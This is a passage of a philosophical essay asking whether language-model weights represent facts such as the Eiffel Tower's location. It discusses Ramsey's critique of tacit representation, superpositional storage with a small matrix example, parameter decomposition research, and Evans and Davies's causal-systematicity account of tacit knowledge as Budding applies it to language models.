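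Other philosophers have also argued that the representations Ramsey favours face similar problems. Facchin claims that even the most demanding account of how structural representations function also fits some receptors, which Ramsey does not count as representations. Morgan goes further and holds that the distinction between the two disappears once we spell it out properly. Tonneau thinks Ramsey's analysis casts doubt on every notion of inner representation. One could take this as a reason to lower the standard for representation, or to conclude that hardly anything inside a brain or a computer represents.

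Philosophers still disagree about whether receptors represent. Artiga (2024) describes "liberal" philosophers, who accept that detectors with very specific triggers can represent, and others who think this extends the concept too far. Even if the liberals are right, that wouldn't settle whether weights represent, because no particular stimulus triggers them.

In a blog post titled *Ramsey Reconsiders Representation*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini broke the argument of Ramsey's book into premises and questioned all but the one about tacit representation, which he accepted. Ramsey replied in the comments that he was not endorsing connectionism, only arguing that if certain connectionist models are correct, there are no beliefs. A reader who finds this crazy, he said, may take it as a reason to reject the models. He also described himself as a defender of representationalism against "a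 sort of creeping deflationism", in which virtually everything turns out to represent.

That is a good answer to the objection that Ramsey sets the standard too high, because a standard that a vase can meet is useless. But it doesn't show whether a network's weights are like a vase in the relevant way. Piccinini's agreement doesn't settle this either, because he describes tacit representation as representation without vehicles, and someone who says that weights represent facts may well think that the weights are the vehicles.

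### Explaining why the answer is right

Sprevak challenges premise 3 most directly. His example is a person who reasons successfully about the edges in front of her. To explain her success, as opposed to her movements, we normally assume that activity in certain visual cells represents those edges and that she relies on this activity. Sprevak concludes that a receptor can count as a representation because of its wider role in explaining success, even if responding reliably isn't enough. He is writing about receptors and inner models, but we can ask whether the same reasoning works for weights.

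The prompt, the weights and the computation are enough to explain why a model answers "Paris", but not why that answer is right. The model differs in an important way from a shattering vase, which leaves no correctness to explain because shattering isn't true or false.

Ramsey could still explain the correct answer without attributing any content to the weights. People who knew where the tower is wrote about it, and training adjusted the weights until the model continued such texts well, so its answers tend to match what those people wrote. The content in this explanation belongs to their sentences. As Sprevak points out, Ramsey does not object to representations outside the mind, such as written words.

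The same explanation applies to mistakes. Suppose nearly every text in the training data gives the wrong birthplace for some minor poet. Training then works as its designers intended, but the model gives a false answer. Nothing in the model is broken, unlike a gun that fails to fire because its pin has snapped. Ramsey himself says that one reason for positing representations is to explain faulty behaviour by false representations of the world. But on his view, the texts and the answer could be false while the model has only a disposition to give that answer.

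So a single answer, true or false, probably can't refute premise 3, but a group of related answers might. Suppose a model wrongly places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If it also describes the ticket sellers as speaking Italian and recommends an afternoon at the nearby Colosseum, a false representation of where the tower is would explain why these mistakes go together. A list of separate dispositions wouldn't explain this, and the training history might not either if no training text had connected the tower with Italian ticket sellers.

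Ramsey could reply that one structure often grounds many dispositions. The molecular structure of a glass explains why it shatters when struck and why it rings when tapped, and it represents neither. This is a fair reply, so finding a single cause behind many answers would not be enough on its own to show representation. But the model's answers share a subject, even when they share no words or are in different languages. To describe the disposition that covers all of them, we would have to say something like "the model tends to answer as if the tower were in Rome", which brings back the content that the word "disposition" was meant to replace. If we can predict the model's answers in new cases only by asking what would follow if the tower were in Rome, then content somewhere in the model helps explain those answers.

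A defender of weights would still have to show that the weights themselves act as a representation. Perhaps the model forms an activation that represents Rome each time someone mentions the tower, and its later steps use that activation. Ramsey could then accept the activation as a representation and treat the weights as the machinery that reliably produces it. The model makes the same mistake in unrelated conversations, which share no activations, so the cause of the mistake must last from one conversation to the next. But that doesn't show that the cause is a representation, since the sag in the spring also lasts without representing anything.

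Remaining in place when the tower is absent is also not enough to make the weights representations. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* lists Ramsey among many philosophers who distinguish representations from mere causal links by requiring representations to be decoupled from specific stimulus conditions. The weights are independent of any particular prompt, but the spring also keeps its sag when the load is gone. A successful reply to Ramsey would therefore have to identify a state of the weights, however widely spread, and show that it can be wrong about the tower without being damaged. It would also have to show that the model uses that state as a stand-in for the tower's location, and that we couldn't describe this use equally well by saying that the weights dispose the model to produce the right activation.

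## If all facts share the same weights, is any fact stored separately?

To answer Ramsey, someone would have to find a state of a model's weights that represents where the Eiffel Tower is. This would be easier if every fact had its own weights. But in a trained network, the weights that help produce "Paris" generally also help produce "Berlin" and correct grammar. Philosophers call storing many items in the same weights superpositional storage. If facts are stored this way, perhaps nothing in the weights is about the tower in particular.

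### What it means to share weights

Tim van Gelder's essay "What Is the 'D' in 'PDP'?" (1991) examined what connectionists meant by calling representations "distributed". (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, is another name for connectionism.) Sometimes they meant only that each item takes up many units. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, van Gelder wanted a stronger notion. He counted two items as superposed only if the same resources represent both, as when a network has "multiple different associations encoded in one set of weights". Two photographs in an album aren't superposed, because each takes up many dots of ink but they don't share any.

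Superposition comes in degrees. Two facts might share all their weights or only a few, and the amount of sharing depends on what counts as a resource. If a model used the same layers for facts about Paris and penguins, but different rows of each matrix, the facts would share layers but not weights.

Andy Clark emphasised superposition in *Associative Engines* (1993). According to Stich's *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (1994), Clark thought it was one of three features that made the networks he favoured special. The other two were that a network may represent the same thing differently in different contexts, and that learning can give it new powers of representation. *Superpositional connectionism* (1993) argues that breaking items down into many small features isn't enough to make networks distinctive, because classical programs can do that too.

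Interpretability researchers use "superposition" in a related but different sense. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* defines it as representing more features than there are neurons by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. This works best when only a few features are active at a time. At the word "Tower", for instance, one activation vector might combine features for Paris, iron and tourism. Superpositional storage concerns the weights, so finding many features in one activation vector doesn't show how a network stores facts.

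### Two items in four weights

A very small example shows how several items can share weights without getting mixed up. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and therefore four weights. It has to return the value $v_1=(1,1)$ when it receives the key $k_1=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the value $v_2=(1,-1)$ when it receives the key $k_2=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. We can store each pair by multiplying every entry of the value by every entry of the key, which gives a matrix, and then adding the two matrices together:

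$$W = v_1k_1^{\top}+v_2k_2^{\top} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2&0\\0&\sqrt2\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W$ by $k_1$ gives exactly $(1,1)$, and multiplying it by $k_2$ gives exactly $(1,-1)$, but both pairs contribute to each of the four weights. Each pair supplies half of the 1.41 in the top left corner. In the top right corner, one pair supplies 0.71 and the other −0.71, so the weight is zero. An engineer who looked only at that weight might think that neither pair had contributed to it.

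We would get the same matrix if we had stored two different pairs, with $(1,0)$ leading to $(\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ leading to $(0,\sqrt2)$. $W$ multiplies any vector by $\sqrt2$, so any two perpendicular keys of length 1 would produce it, as long as each value was $\sqrt2$ times its key. Someone who had only the matrix couldn't work out which pairs we had stored, whereas someone who had a database could list its rows.

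If the layer only ever receives the keys $k_1$ and $k_2$, we have a good reason to say that it stores our original pairs. In a transformer, the earlier layers determine the keys, so a claim about what an MLP matrix stores is partly a claim about the layers before it.

Our layer recalled both values exactly because the keys were perpendicular, and there is no room for a third perpendicular key in two dimensions. If we add a pair that leads from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, the bottom left weight changes from 0 to 1, and $k_1$ now yields $(1, 1.71)$ instead of $(1,1)$. In general, the output for a key $k_j$ of length 1 is

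$$Wk_j = v_j+\sum_{i\neq j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i$$

so every other pair intrudes to the extent that its key overlaps with $k_j$. (Changing a single stored pair by adding a correction to the matrix has the same side effect.)

Interference doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the network picks whichever stored value is closest to the output. The output for $k_1$, $(1,1.71)$, is closest to $(1,1)$, so $k_1$ retrieves the right value, and so does $k_2$. The new key retrieves the wrong value because its output, $(1.41,1)$, is closest to $(1,1)$ rather than the correct value, $(0,1)$.

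Interference can also be useful. Clark argues in *Minimal Rationalism* that when a cue fits several stored patterns, the network produces something like an average of them. If the patterns have something in common, the network can often produce a sensible output for a case that was not in its training data.

### Sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) is the main reason superpositional storage became a philosophical problem. It argues that if human memory works this way, beliefs do not exist. Ramsey's later reply to Piccinini also makes a conditional claim.

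Ramsey and his co-authors begin with our ordinary idea of belief. They hold that we treat beliefs as separate states that have content and cause other beliefs and behaviour, and they call these assumptions propositional modularity. For example, we assume that Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

We also assume that one belief can influence a person's thinking while another does not. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. We would ordinarily say that there is a fact about which belief he actually relied on.

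Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network that seems to have nothing like this. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which makes 68 connection weights if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Eight inputs coded a proposition's subject and the other eight coded its predicate. They trained the network on ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in the training set.

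Each judgement depends on many weights, and each weight helps store information about many propositions, so the researchers found no part of Network A that represented "Dogs have fur" in particular. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition helped cause the network's response to another.

Ramsey and his co-authors trained Network B in the same way with one more proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a traditional model of memory, one could point to the added item. The two networks differed in many of their weights, and none of these differences corresponded to the new proposition. Any number of other networks could also store the information that dogs have fur, and they saw nothing that all of these would have in common when described as networks. Psychologists who accepted such models would therefore have no use for the category of people who believe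 that dogs have fur.

The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it looks. Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with many different weights, even after training on identical data. So comparing two separately trained networks can't isolate what "Fish have eggs" contributed. It would be fairer to train Network A a little further on the new proposition and see which weights changed, although many probably still would.

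### Did the other facts do anything?

Even when stored items share weights, it can still make sense to ask which of them contributed to an output. When our small matrix receives $k_1$, the second pair contributes $(k_2\cdot k_1)v_2$, which is zero, even though every weight that pair helped to set is in use. After we add the third pair, we can also calculate its contribution to the output for $k_1$, which is $(0, 0.71)$.

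However, these answers depend on how we divide up the matrix. If we say it stores the pairs for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, then $k_1$ gets its answer from both, since one supplies $(1,0)$ and the other $(0,1)$. The multiplication is the same either way. We can choose between the descriptions if we know what we stored or which keys will arrive, but not by examining the four weights. Network A is harder still. Its hidden units don't simply add up their inputs, so we can't assume its output is a sum of contributions from separate propositions.

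Ramsey and his co-authors considered the objection that networks might store propositions separately in some unnoticed way. A sentence in a word processor, like the scattered symbols in Morgan's objection, may have no single location in memory, yet an expert could erase it without changing the rest of the text. They admitted that they couldn't rule this out for networks and that finding such a hidden system would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that one was likely. *Connectionism isn't magic*, a reply to their paper, criticizes the argument at its weakest point, its dependence on the lack of easily identifiable symbols.

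Later work on small networks shows that we shouldn't assume either answer. LibreTexts describes an experiment in which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone trained a network on a logic problem, worked out what each of its 16 hidden units did, and then removed the units one at a time. Removing a unit with a more local function caused more severe and more specific damage. This shows that training can produce parts with fairly specific functions, though not that networks keep facts in separate places.

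Some critics raised another objection, suggesting that the belief that dogs have fur is the network's disposition to produce a certain activation pattern when it receives that proposition. Unlike an activation pattern, a disposition lasts between uses, as beliefs do. You probably believed that kangaroos are marsupials before you read this sentence, even though you weren't thinking about it. Ramsey and his co-authors replied that dispositions last long enough but aren't separate in the right way. While the network responds to one proposition, it also has dispositions to respond to many others, and they could find no clear sense in which any of these does or doesn't help to cause the present response.

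This reply is a problem for the view that each disposition is a belief, but not for the view Ramsey later defended. One structure can ground any number of dispositions, so someone who thinks that weights merely ground dispositions doesn't have to find a separate piece of the network for each one. But someone who thinks that the weights represent the tower's location has to explain what makes them represent this fact as well as all the others.

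### Do beliefs have to be separate things?

One could accept everything Ramsey and his co-authors said about networks and still reject their conclusion about beliefs. Clark argues in *Beyond Eliminativism* that a good higher-level description may group together physically quite different mechanisms. Coins, banknotes and bank balances have little in common physically, but economists have good reason to call them all money. Similarly, "believes that dogs have fur" might group together people, or networks, that share no describable internal part.

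In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark applies this to individual beliefs. To say that Pepa believes the sun will shine is to place her in a web of possible actions and responses, which many different mechanisms may produce. Studies of brain damage suggest that abilities which seem unified, such as recognising people, depend on a surprising assortment of parts. Clark does not think this threatens the ordinary description, because it is about the whole person's skills. So we can distinguish Pepa's beliefs by what she is ready to do, even if we can't find them separately inside her head.

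Clark's defence of belief makes two concessions that are a problem for anyone who wants weights to represent facts. He allows that perhaps the only vehicles of the contents of beliefs are whole organisms in their surroundings. By analogy, the model as a whole might know where the tower is even if its weights don't represent this, and Dennett's view also allows that combination. Clark also denies that beliefs have to be causes in any straightforward sense, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

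Stich, who had co-written the original argument, made the more basic complaint that Clark and other connectionists talked constantly about representation without explaining which parts of a network represent, or what they represent. A network gradually gets better at recognising a pattern. Does it begin to represent the pattern at some point in training, or does it represent it more and more? When, if ever, does it misrepresent the pattern? Superpositional storage doesn't answer these questions, because it is an account of how items share weights, not of what gives them content.

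Egan's reply, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), keeps beliefs as inner causes. Ramsey and his co-authors argue that because no discrete part of the network represents a proposition, the network's representation of it has no causal role. Egan points out that this follows only if a representation has to be a discrete part to have effects, which they don't argue for.

She adds that particular beliefs could still be causes even if the theory of networks had no terms for the states that realise them. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists say causes the disease even if biochemists have no law about this particular structure. The example is unfortunate, since the disease is caused by a change to a single letter of DNA, and few causes are more discrete. But her general point doesn't depend on it, because scientists often identify causes that look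 arbitrary at a lower level of description.

Egan also thinks that ordinary people assume much less about beliefs than Ramsey and his co-authors suppose. Children can attribute beliefs and desires competently by about the age of six, and she finds no evidence that they have any view about how these states work inside a person. What they do assume is that beliefs are inside the person and cause behaviour. This is enough to exclude a robot whose every movement Martians control from a distance, but not a network with superposed weights. It isn't even clear that we can lose beliefs one at a time, because if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. (The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further and doubts that beliefs are discrete items at all.)

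These seem to be good reasons to think that a network could have beliefs without storing them separately, but they don't show that its weights represent each fact. Egan's gene is a particular stretch of DNA that geneticists can find and follow from parent to child. To use the comparison for weights, we would need a higher-level description that lets us pick out whatever is responsible for "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and follow what it does. Egan mentions a simple distributed network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation. So this is possible in principle, and the question is whether anything similar holds for large models.

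### How many facts fit

When Ramsey and his co-authors were writing, some critics doubted that a network could learn even a few thousand propositions. Language models have since removed that doubt. According to *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models*, many interpretability researchers believe that networks encode more facts than they have components. The post describes a network built by hand to recognise valid pairs of first and last names, so that its mechanism was known, and then tests whether a trained network uses the same mechanism.

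Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analysed matrices like the one in our example. A matrix that takes vectors with 1,000 entries can recall values exactly for at most 1,000 perpendicular keys. But a language model only has to give the right answer the highest score, so it can tolerate some interference. The number of pairs a matrix can store then grows in proportion to its number of weights, a million here, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that a small transformer could store a set of artificial facts in either its attention matrices or its MLP layer, and could trade one off against the other.

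Other researchers have measured capacity in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and found that the models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, provided that training repeated each fact often enough. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, so that there was nothing to learn except the strings, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The two figures are compatible, since the first is for knowledge that a model can use to answer questions and the second is for memorisation of any kind.

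Specifying which of 1,024 equally likely cities somebody was born in takes ten bits, or about five parameters at the lower figure. This is an average, so it doesn't mean that five particular weights hold that person's birthplace. A database with a separate row for each person also has a capacity in bits. These measurements show how much a network can reproduce, not how facts are divided among its weights, so Ramsey and his co-authors could accept all of them without changing their minds.

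The calculation does remove one reason for thinking that separate storage is impossible. Even if there are too few neurons for each fact to have its own, on these figures there are several weights for every fact. Each fact could therefore correspond to its own pattern of contributions across all the weights, just as $v_1k_1^{\top}$ and $v_2k_2^{\top}$ are different patterns across the same four weights. Training may not produce anything so orderly, however.

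### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such patterns. Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treated all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and searched for a way to write it as a sum of simpler lists:

$$\theta=\theta_1+\theta_2+\dots+\theta_n$$

The pieces had to add up to the original weights. The network had to need as few of them as possible for any given input, and each piece had to be as simple as possible.

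Our matrix shows why they needed all these requirements. Many sets of pieces add up to $\sqrt2$ times the identity matrix, so the sum alone doesn't tell us which set to choose. Suppose the layer only receives $k_1$ and $k_2$. If we split the matrix into the pairs we originally stored, each input needs one piece. If we split it into the pairs for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each input needs both, so the original split is better. We could also leave the matrix whole, as a single piece, but that piece would be more complicated than either piece in the original split.

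The method therefore avoids the ambiguity by using the inputs as well as the weights. This seems reasonable, since what a layer stores for the rest of the network depends on the keys it receives. But researchers who choose different inputs may get different pieces from the same weights. If our layer only ever received $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, for example, the method would produce the other split.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks with known mechanisms, including some that had to represent more features than they had dimensions or compute more functions than they had neurons. The method recovered those mechanisms, but it needed a great deal of computation, and its results depended heavily on how the researchers set it up. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the computation and made the results less sensitive to the setup. They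 restricted each piece to the form $v_1k_1^{\top}$, a single key paired with a single value, and trained a predictor to estimate which pieces matter for each input. They then checked the estimates by randomly weakening the pieces predicted not to matter. Their networks were slightly larger than the earlier ones but still toys, so we can't infer from these results how a model like Ministral-3-8B stores the location of the Eiffel Tower.

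If researchers found a piece of a language model's weights that the model needs for questions about where the Eiffel Tower is and for nothing else, it would be the kind of hidden system that Ramsey and his co-authors said would seriously undermine their argument. They would have to give up the claim that no stored item is ever active while others are inactive. But researchers may well find something less tidy, such as one piece that helps with every question about which city a landmark is in and others that help with everything to do with Paris. In that case no piece would have the content "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", though the pieces together would produce the answer.

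Even a piece of the network devoted entirely to the tower wouldn't refute Ramsey's later claim that being discrete isn't enough to make something a representation. A gun's firing pin is a discrete part with one job, and it doesn't represent anything. If Egan is right, representations don't have to be discrete at all. Finding the piece would still give the two sides something definite to argue about, namely what it does in the network and whether we need to mention the tower to explain it.

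## What would make a disposition tacit knowledge of one particular thing?

A gun's firing pin does one job, so there is little to ask about how its dispositions are organised. A speaker of English can understand any number of sentences, and a language model can answer a great many questions. For both, we can ask whether one internal state underlies several abilities or each ability has its own state. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies based an account of tacit knowledge on this question. They accept that tacit knowledge consists of dispositions, but hold that someone tacitly knows a particular rule only if her dispositions have the right causal organisation.

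### Quine's challenge

Noam Chomsky explained how people speak by saying that they tacitly know grammatical rules, which most of them could never state. In 1970 W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules fit the same speech. We can say which rule a speaker follows if she has learned it by heart and consults it. But when she has no explicit rule, it is hard to see what could make one set guide her speech while another merely fits it.

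To illustrate the problem, Budding describes a network that correctly sorts photographs of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit a rule about ears, pointy for cats and floppy for dogs, and also a rule about pupils, slitted for cats and round for dogs. Testing the network on a photograph of a floppy-eared dog with slitted pupils would help to show which rule fits better. But some sets of rules give the same answer in every possible case, so no new photograph would help to distinguish them.

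The same problem arises for facts. Suppose a model answers "Paris" to ten differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. We can't tell from the answers whether one thing inside the model is responsible for all ten or whether it memorised ten separate pairs of question and answer.

### Ten names and ten predicates

Evans's 1981 reply uses a language with ten names and ten predicates. The name "a" stands for John and "b" for Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy. Each of the hundred sentences joins one predicate to one name, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

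One theory of this language is simply a list that gives the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has a line for each name, a line for each predicate and a principle for combining them. If $m$ is the meaning of a sentence, the structured theory has the form

$$m(Fa) = c\big(p(F),\,n(a)\big)$$

where $n(a)$ is what the name contributes, $p(F)$ is what the predicate contributes and $c$ is the way they combine. The two theories give the same meaning for every sentence, so nothing a competent speaker says could show which of them she tacitly knows.

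Evans proposed that tacit knowledge of a theory is a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own line in the theory. Tacitly knowing the list takes a hundred separate states, while the structured theory takes twenty. These must be real states of the speaker, since otherwise we could attribute either theory to any competent speaker. In Wright's (1986) formulation, the form of a satisfactory theory must reflect the causal structure of the physical states, presumably brain states, that constitute the dispositions.

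Davies developed this into a condition that the inner causes must mirror the theory. Wherever the theory uses one line to derive the meanings of several sentences, one state must help to explain why the speaker understands them all as she does. That state is a causal common factor. A process is causally systematic with respect to the patterns in what it does if it has a common factor for each pattern. Heal (1994) called Davies's version the best account of tacit knowledge then available.

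We can look for common factors in how people learn and lose a language. A speaker with twenty states could learn this one from nineteen sentences, the ten about John and the ten that say someone is bald, since one sentence belongs to both groups. By comparing them, she could work out what every name and predicate contributes and then understand the other eighty-one sentences. A speaker with a hundred states would have to learn each sentence separately. If a head injury destroyed the state for "John", the speaker with twenty states would lose all ten sentences about John and no others. A speaker with a hundred states could lose one sentence about John and keep another.

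Davies added evidence from revision, which can distinguish theories that are even more alike. Suppose a third theory has no separate principle of combination, because each predicate's line already explains how that predicate combines with a name. If a speaker has one state for the principle, changing that state alters how she understands all hundred sentences, whereas the same revision takes ten changes if each predicate has its own version of the principle.

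### Does organisation add content?

Evans and Davies's account avoids Ramsey's complaint that talk of tacit representation adds nothing to a description of behaviour. On their account, two speakers can understand all hundred sentences equally well while only one tacitly knows the structured theory. The claim that she knows it could be false, and it predicts which abilities she would lose together. Calling her knowledge a "mere disposition" therefore leaves out how her dispositions depend on one another.

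But Davies himself saw that the right pattern of loss isn't enough. A blog post on this literature, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), goes through his example. In it, a speaker relies on an inner list of all hundred sentences, stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Each cell needs two types of nutrient, one supplied by row and the other by column. If the supply to the row for "a" fails, the speaker forgets every sentence about John, just as she would if she had lost a state for that name, even though she has only a list.

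Davies's explanation is that the nutrient supply is insensitive to the information in the cells. It would feed them equally well if they held train times. The difference shows when speakers have to revise what they know. If "a" comes to stand for George instead of John, a speaker with a state for that name needs to change only that state, while the speaker with the grid has to rewrite ten cells, which the nutrient supply does nothing to make easier.

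*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why someone couldn't invent a similar story that also gets revision right, and doubts that Davies's account passes the "job description test" of showing that the system is informational and not merely causal. This is Ramsey's question, and such a story is fairly easy to invent. On a toy quiz board, a child presses a button beside a question and a lamp lights beside an answer. Ten of the questions ask in different words where the Eiffel Tower is, and the wires from their buttons join behind the board into one wire that runs to the lamp marked "Paris". That wire is a causal common factor. Cutting it removes all ten answers, and moving it to the lamp marked "Rome" changes all ten. Ramsey could still say that the wire only carries current. The words printed on the board mean something because people read them, and we can explain everything the wire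 does without saying that it represents where the tower is.

The ten buttons have only the tower's location in common, so we can't describe the pattern without mentioning it. That explains why the manufacturer joined those ten wires and not others, but it doesn't show that the wire needs any content to function.

Crispin Wright raised a related objection about language, that a common factor for "a" might be sensitive only to the name as a piece of syntax and not to the fact that it stands for John. Alexander Miller answered that a theory whose success depends on yielding the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its individual lines contain. That seems reasonable as a point about the theory, but it leaves open whether the state inside the speaker is about John, which is what Ramsey wants to know.

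Davies defines tacit knowledge as a kind of causal-explanatory structure, so he could say that the quiz board has a little of it, or that it has none because its inputs and outputs don't have meaning in the sense he requires. If he says the board has some, then "tacit knowledge" may have little to do with knowledge.

Evans had already partly admitted this. A rat that has been sick after eating a certain food will avoid that food, and we might say it believes the food is poisonous. But the rat can only avoid the food, while a person who believes this can also warn her family, poison an enemy or take small doses to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. Evans thought that tacit knowledge of a language is more like the rat's state, because it shows itself only in speaking and understanding and doesn't combine with other beliefs to produce new ones. *Tacit knowledge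 of theories of meaning?* concludes that such a state, which has no connection with reasons or justification, "isn't any form of knowledge".

### Davies on overlapping weights

Davies applied his account to connectionist networks in 1989 and concluded that describing them as having tacit knowledge is only approximately true. A strict common factor requires all inputs of one type to share a property that makes the network process them in the same way. In the language of a hundred sentences, containing the letter "a" could be that property. Davies calls this requirement syntactic structure, although it concerns the physical form of the inputs and isn't specific to grammar.

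A network with distributed representations may have no such property. Paul Smolensky argued that such a network represents the same word by somewhat different patterns of activation in different contexts. In Budding's example, the pattern for coffee in "drinking coffee" may differ from the pattern in "a cup of coffee". Suppose "a cup of coffee" activates units 1 and 2, "drinking coffee" activates units 2 and 3, and "coffee beans" activates units 3 and 1. Any two of these phrases share a unit, and therefore the weights that lead from it. But no unit is active for all three, so the network has no common factor for coffee at this stage. Damage to unit 1 would impair two of the phrases but not the third. With more units and contexts, the phrases could overlap much more and still have nothing common to all of them.

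If people's thinking is causally systematic, as Davies argued, then strict systematicity is a problem for anyone who wants to explain thinking with networks like this. Many connectionists were untroubled by this conclusion. According to *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990), the standard view was that a set of classical rules describes an idealised part of what a network does but doesn't explain it, and that the network doesn't tacitly know the rules. The article contrasts this with a "rogue" model, in which one system, or one aspect of a system, does embody the knowledge that the rules describe. A large network could therefore be causally systematic in some respects and not in others, and Davies's verdict on distributed networks would not settle the question for every model.

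In 1998 Jürgen Schröder objected that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same group as look-up tables. A table with a separate entry for each sentence fails the criterion because its entries have no common factors. A distributed network shares nearly everything, but not in the pattern the strict criterion requires, so it fails too. Grouping the two together leaves out most of what is interesting about networks. A network can often generalise to new cases, while a table can't answer a question that has no entry, and damage to a few of a network's weights may slightly affect hundreds of answers.

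Schröder proposed a modified version of causal systematicity and connected it with the fact that one categorical basis can ground several dispositions. This would allow us to credit a network with rules even when it has no separate part for each. But one categorical basis can also ground several dispositions in a glass, so the account is open to Ramsey's objection. Schröder also held that an implicit rule might be psychologically real without having effects of its own. A defender of tacit facts could similarly say that a model has the fact about the tower even though no state with just that content causes its answers. But this would bring back Quine's difficulty, because Davies relied on causes to say which rules a system has.

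### Budding's case for language models

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, even though Davies denied that the networks he knew had it. She takes three constraints from him: syntactic structure, semantic description and causal systematicity. Semantic description requires the inputs and outputs to stand for something. Neither Davies nor Budding spells out what this involves, but Budding thinks that strings of words qualify because words conventionally refer to things. Causal systematicity is the main constraint. It means that one common factor should cause all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, and another should cause all the answers about the Brandenburg Gate.

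Budding follows Davies in not requiring the common factors themselves to have a semantic description. A model could then tacitly know that the tower is in Paris without having any internal state that means this. That makes her conclusion easier to defend, but it also means Ramsey could accept it. She sets aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense, and is mainly interested in using it to explain and change what models do.

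She relaxes the requirement of syntactic structure, asking only that the model give similar vectors to inputs with similar meanings, rather than that all inputs of a type share an identical property. She credits this similarity to the embedding layer, which supplies the first vector for each token. Words with related meanings tend to get nearby vectors there, and she argues that this leads the model towards processing them similarly.

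This concession is unnecessary for some prompts. A transformer looks up the same starting vector for a token regardless of context, so two prompts that both contain "Eiffel Tower" share an identical property at the input. The vectors begin to differ only when attention brings in the context, which is where Davies's worry about coffee applies. For other prompts, the concession doesn't help enough. "The iron lady on the Champ de Mars" also refers to the tower, but there is no reason to expect the embedding layer to place "iron" or "lady" near "Eiffel". If the model ends up treating the two descriptions alike, the later blocks must have brought their vectors together, so nearness would be a result of processing by the weights rather than a condition the inputs meet beforehand.

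Nearness also can't ensure that all inputs of a type engage the same mechanism, which is what syntactic structure did for Davies. A look-up table could store a million prompts with their answers and give any new prompt the answer of the stored prompt with the closest vector. Similar inputs would have similar vectors, and the table would handle many paraphrases well. But two wordings of the same question could get their answers from separate entries, so the table might have no common factor for the tower. A model must also treat some inputs with similar vectors differently, since two famous towers may have very similar vectors even though they are in different countries.

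It may still be right to relax Davies's constraint. The strict version seems to ask too much, because a mechanism can respond in the same way to inputs that are merely similar, as a lock can open for keys cut slightly differently. But once the constraint covers similar inputs as well as identical ones, we need separate evidence that similar inputs use the same mechanism. Budding says this is difficult to confirm directly, and she relies on Meng and colleagues' editing experiments, in which answers to paraphrased prompts mostly changed to match the edit and answers to unrelated prompts mostly stayed the same.

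An intervention is the right kind of evidence because changing a common factor should alter every answer that depends on it, while changing one memorised pair should alter only one. Budding calls the results preliminary because some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases and others affected unrelated answers. She suggests that an edit may have missed the common factor, or that common factors may not have sharp boundaries in distributed networks. If the boundaries are blurred, her conclusion is close to Davies's view that tacit knowledge describes networks approximately, and they disagree mainly about how good the approximation has to be. She adds that a common factor could extend over several layers, which would make it hard to find by changing just one.

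Budding also thinks it reasonable to expect tacit knowledge in newer models because they perform much better, but performance is poor evidence for this. Quine's challenge arises because systems with different organisation can give the same answers, and a model could improve by memorising more pairs.

### How much should one common factor cover?

Budding's main example is a toy network that only says which city a landmark is in. For that network, "everything about the Eiffel Tower" and "every way of asking where the Eiffel Tower is" cover the same inputs. They cover different inputs for a real model, which can also say how tall the tower is and who built it. So before looking for a causal common factor, we need to say which answers it should explain. There are at least three possible sets of answers, and evidence that a common factor explains one set may not be evidence that it explains another.

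The narrowest kind of factor covers a set of paraphrases, such as "The Eiffel Tower is the main tourist attraction in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to the city of". The editing results support this kind most directly, but it is modest compared with Evans's language. A model with one such factor for each fact would be like a speaker who knows the hundred sentences as a list, with a separate state for each, except that she also recognises each sentence in several wordings.

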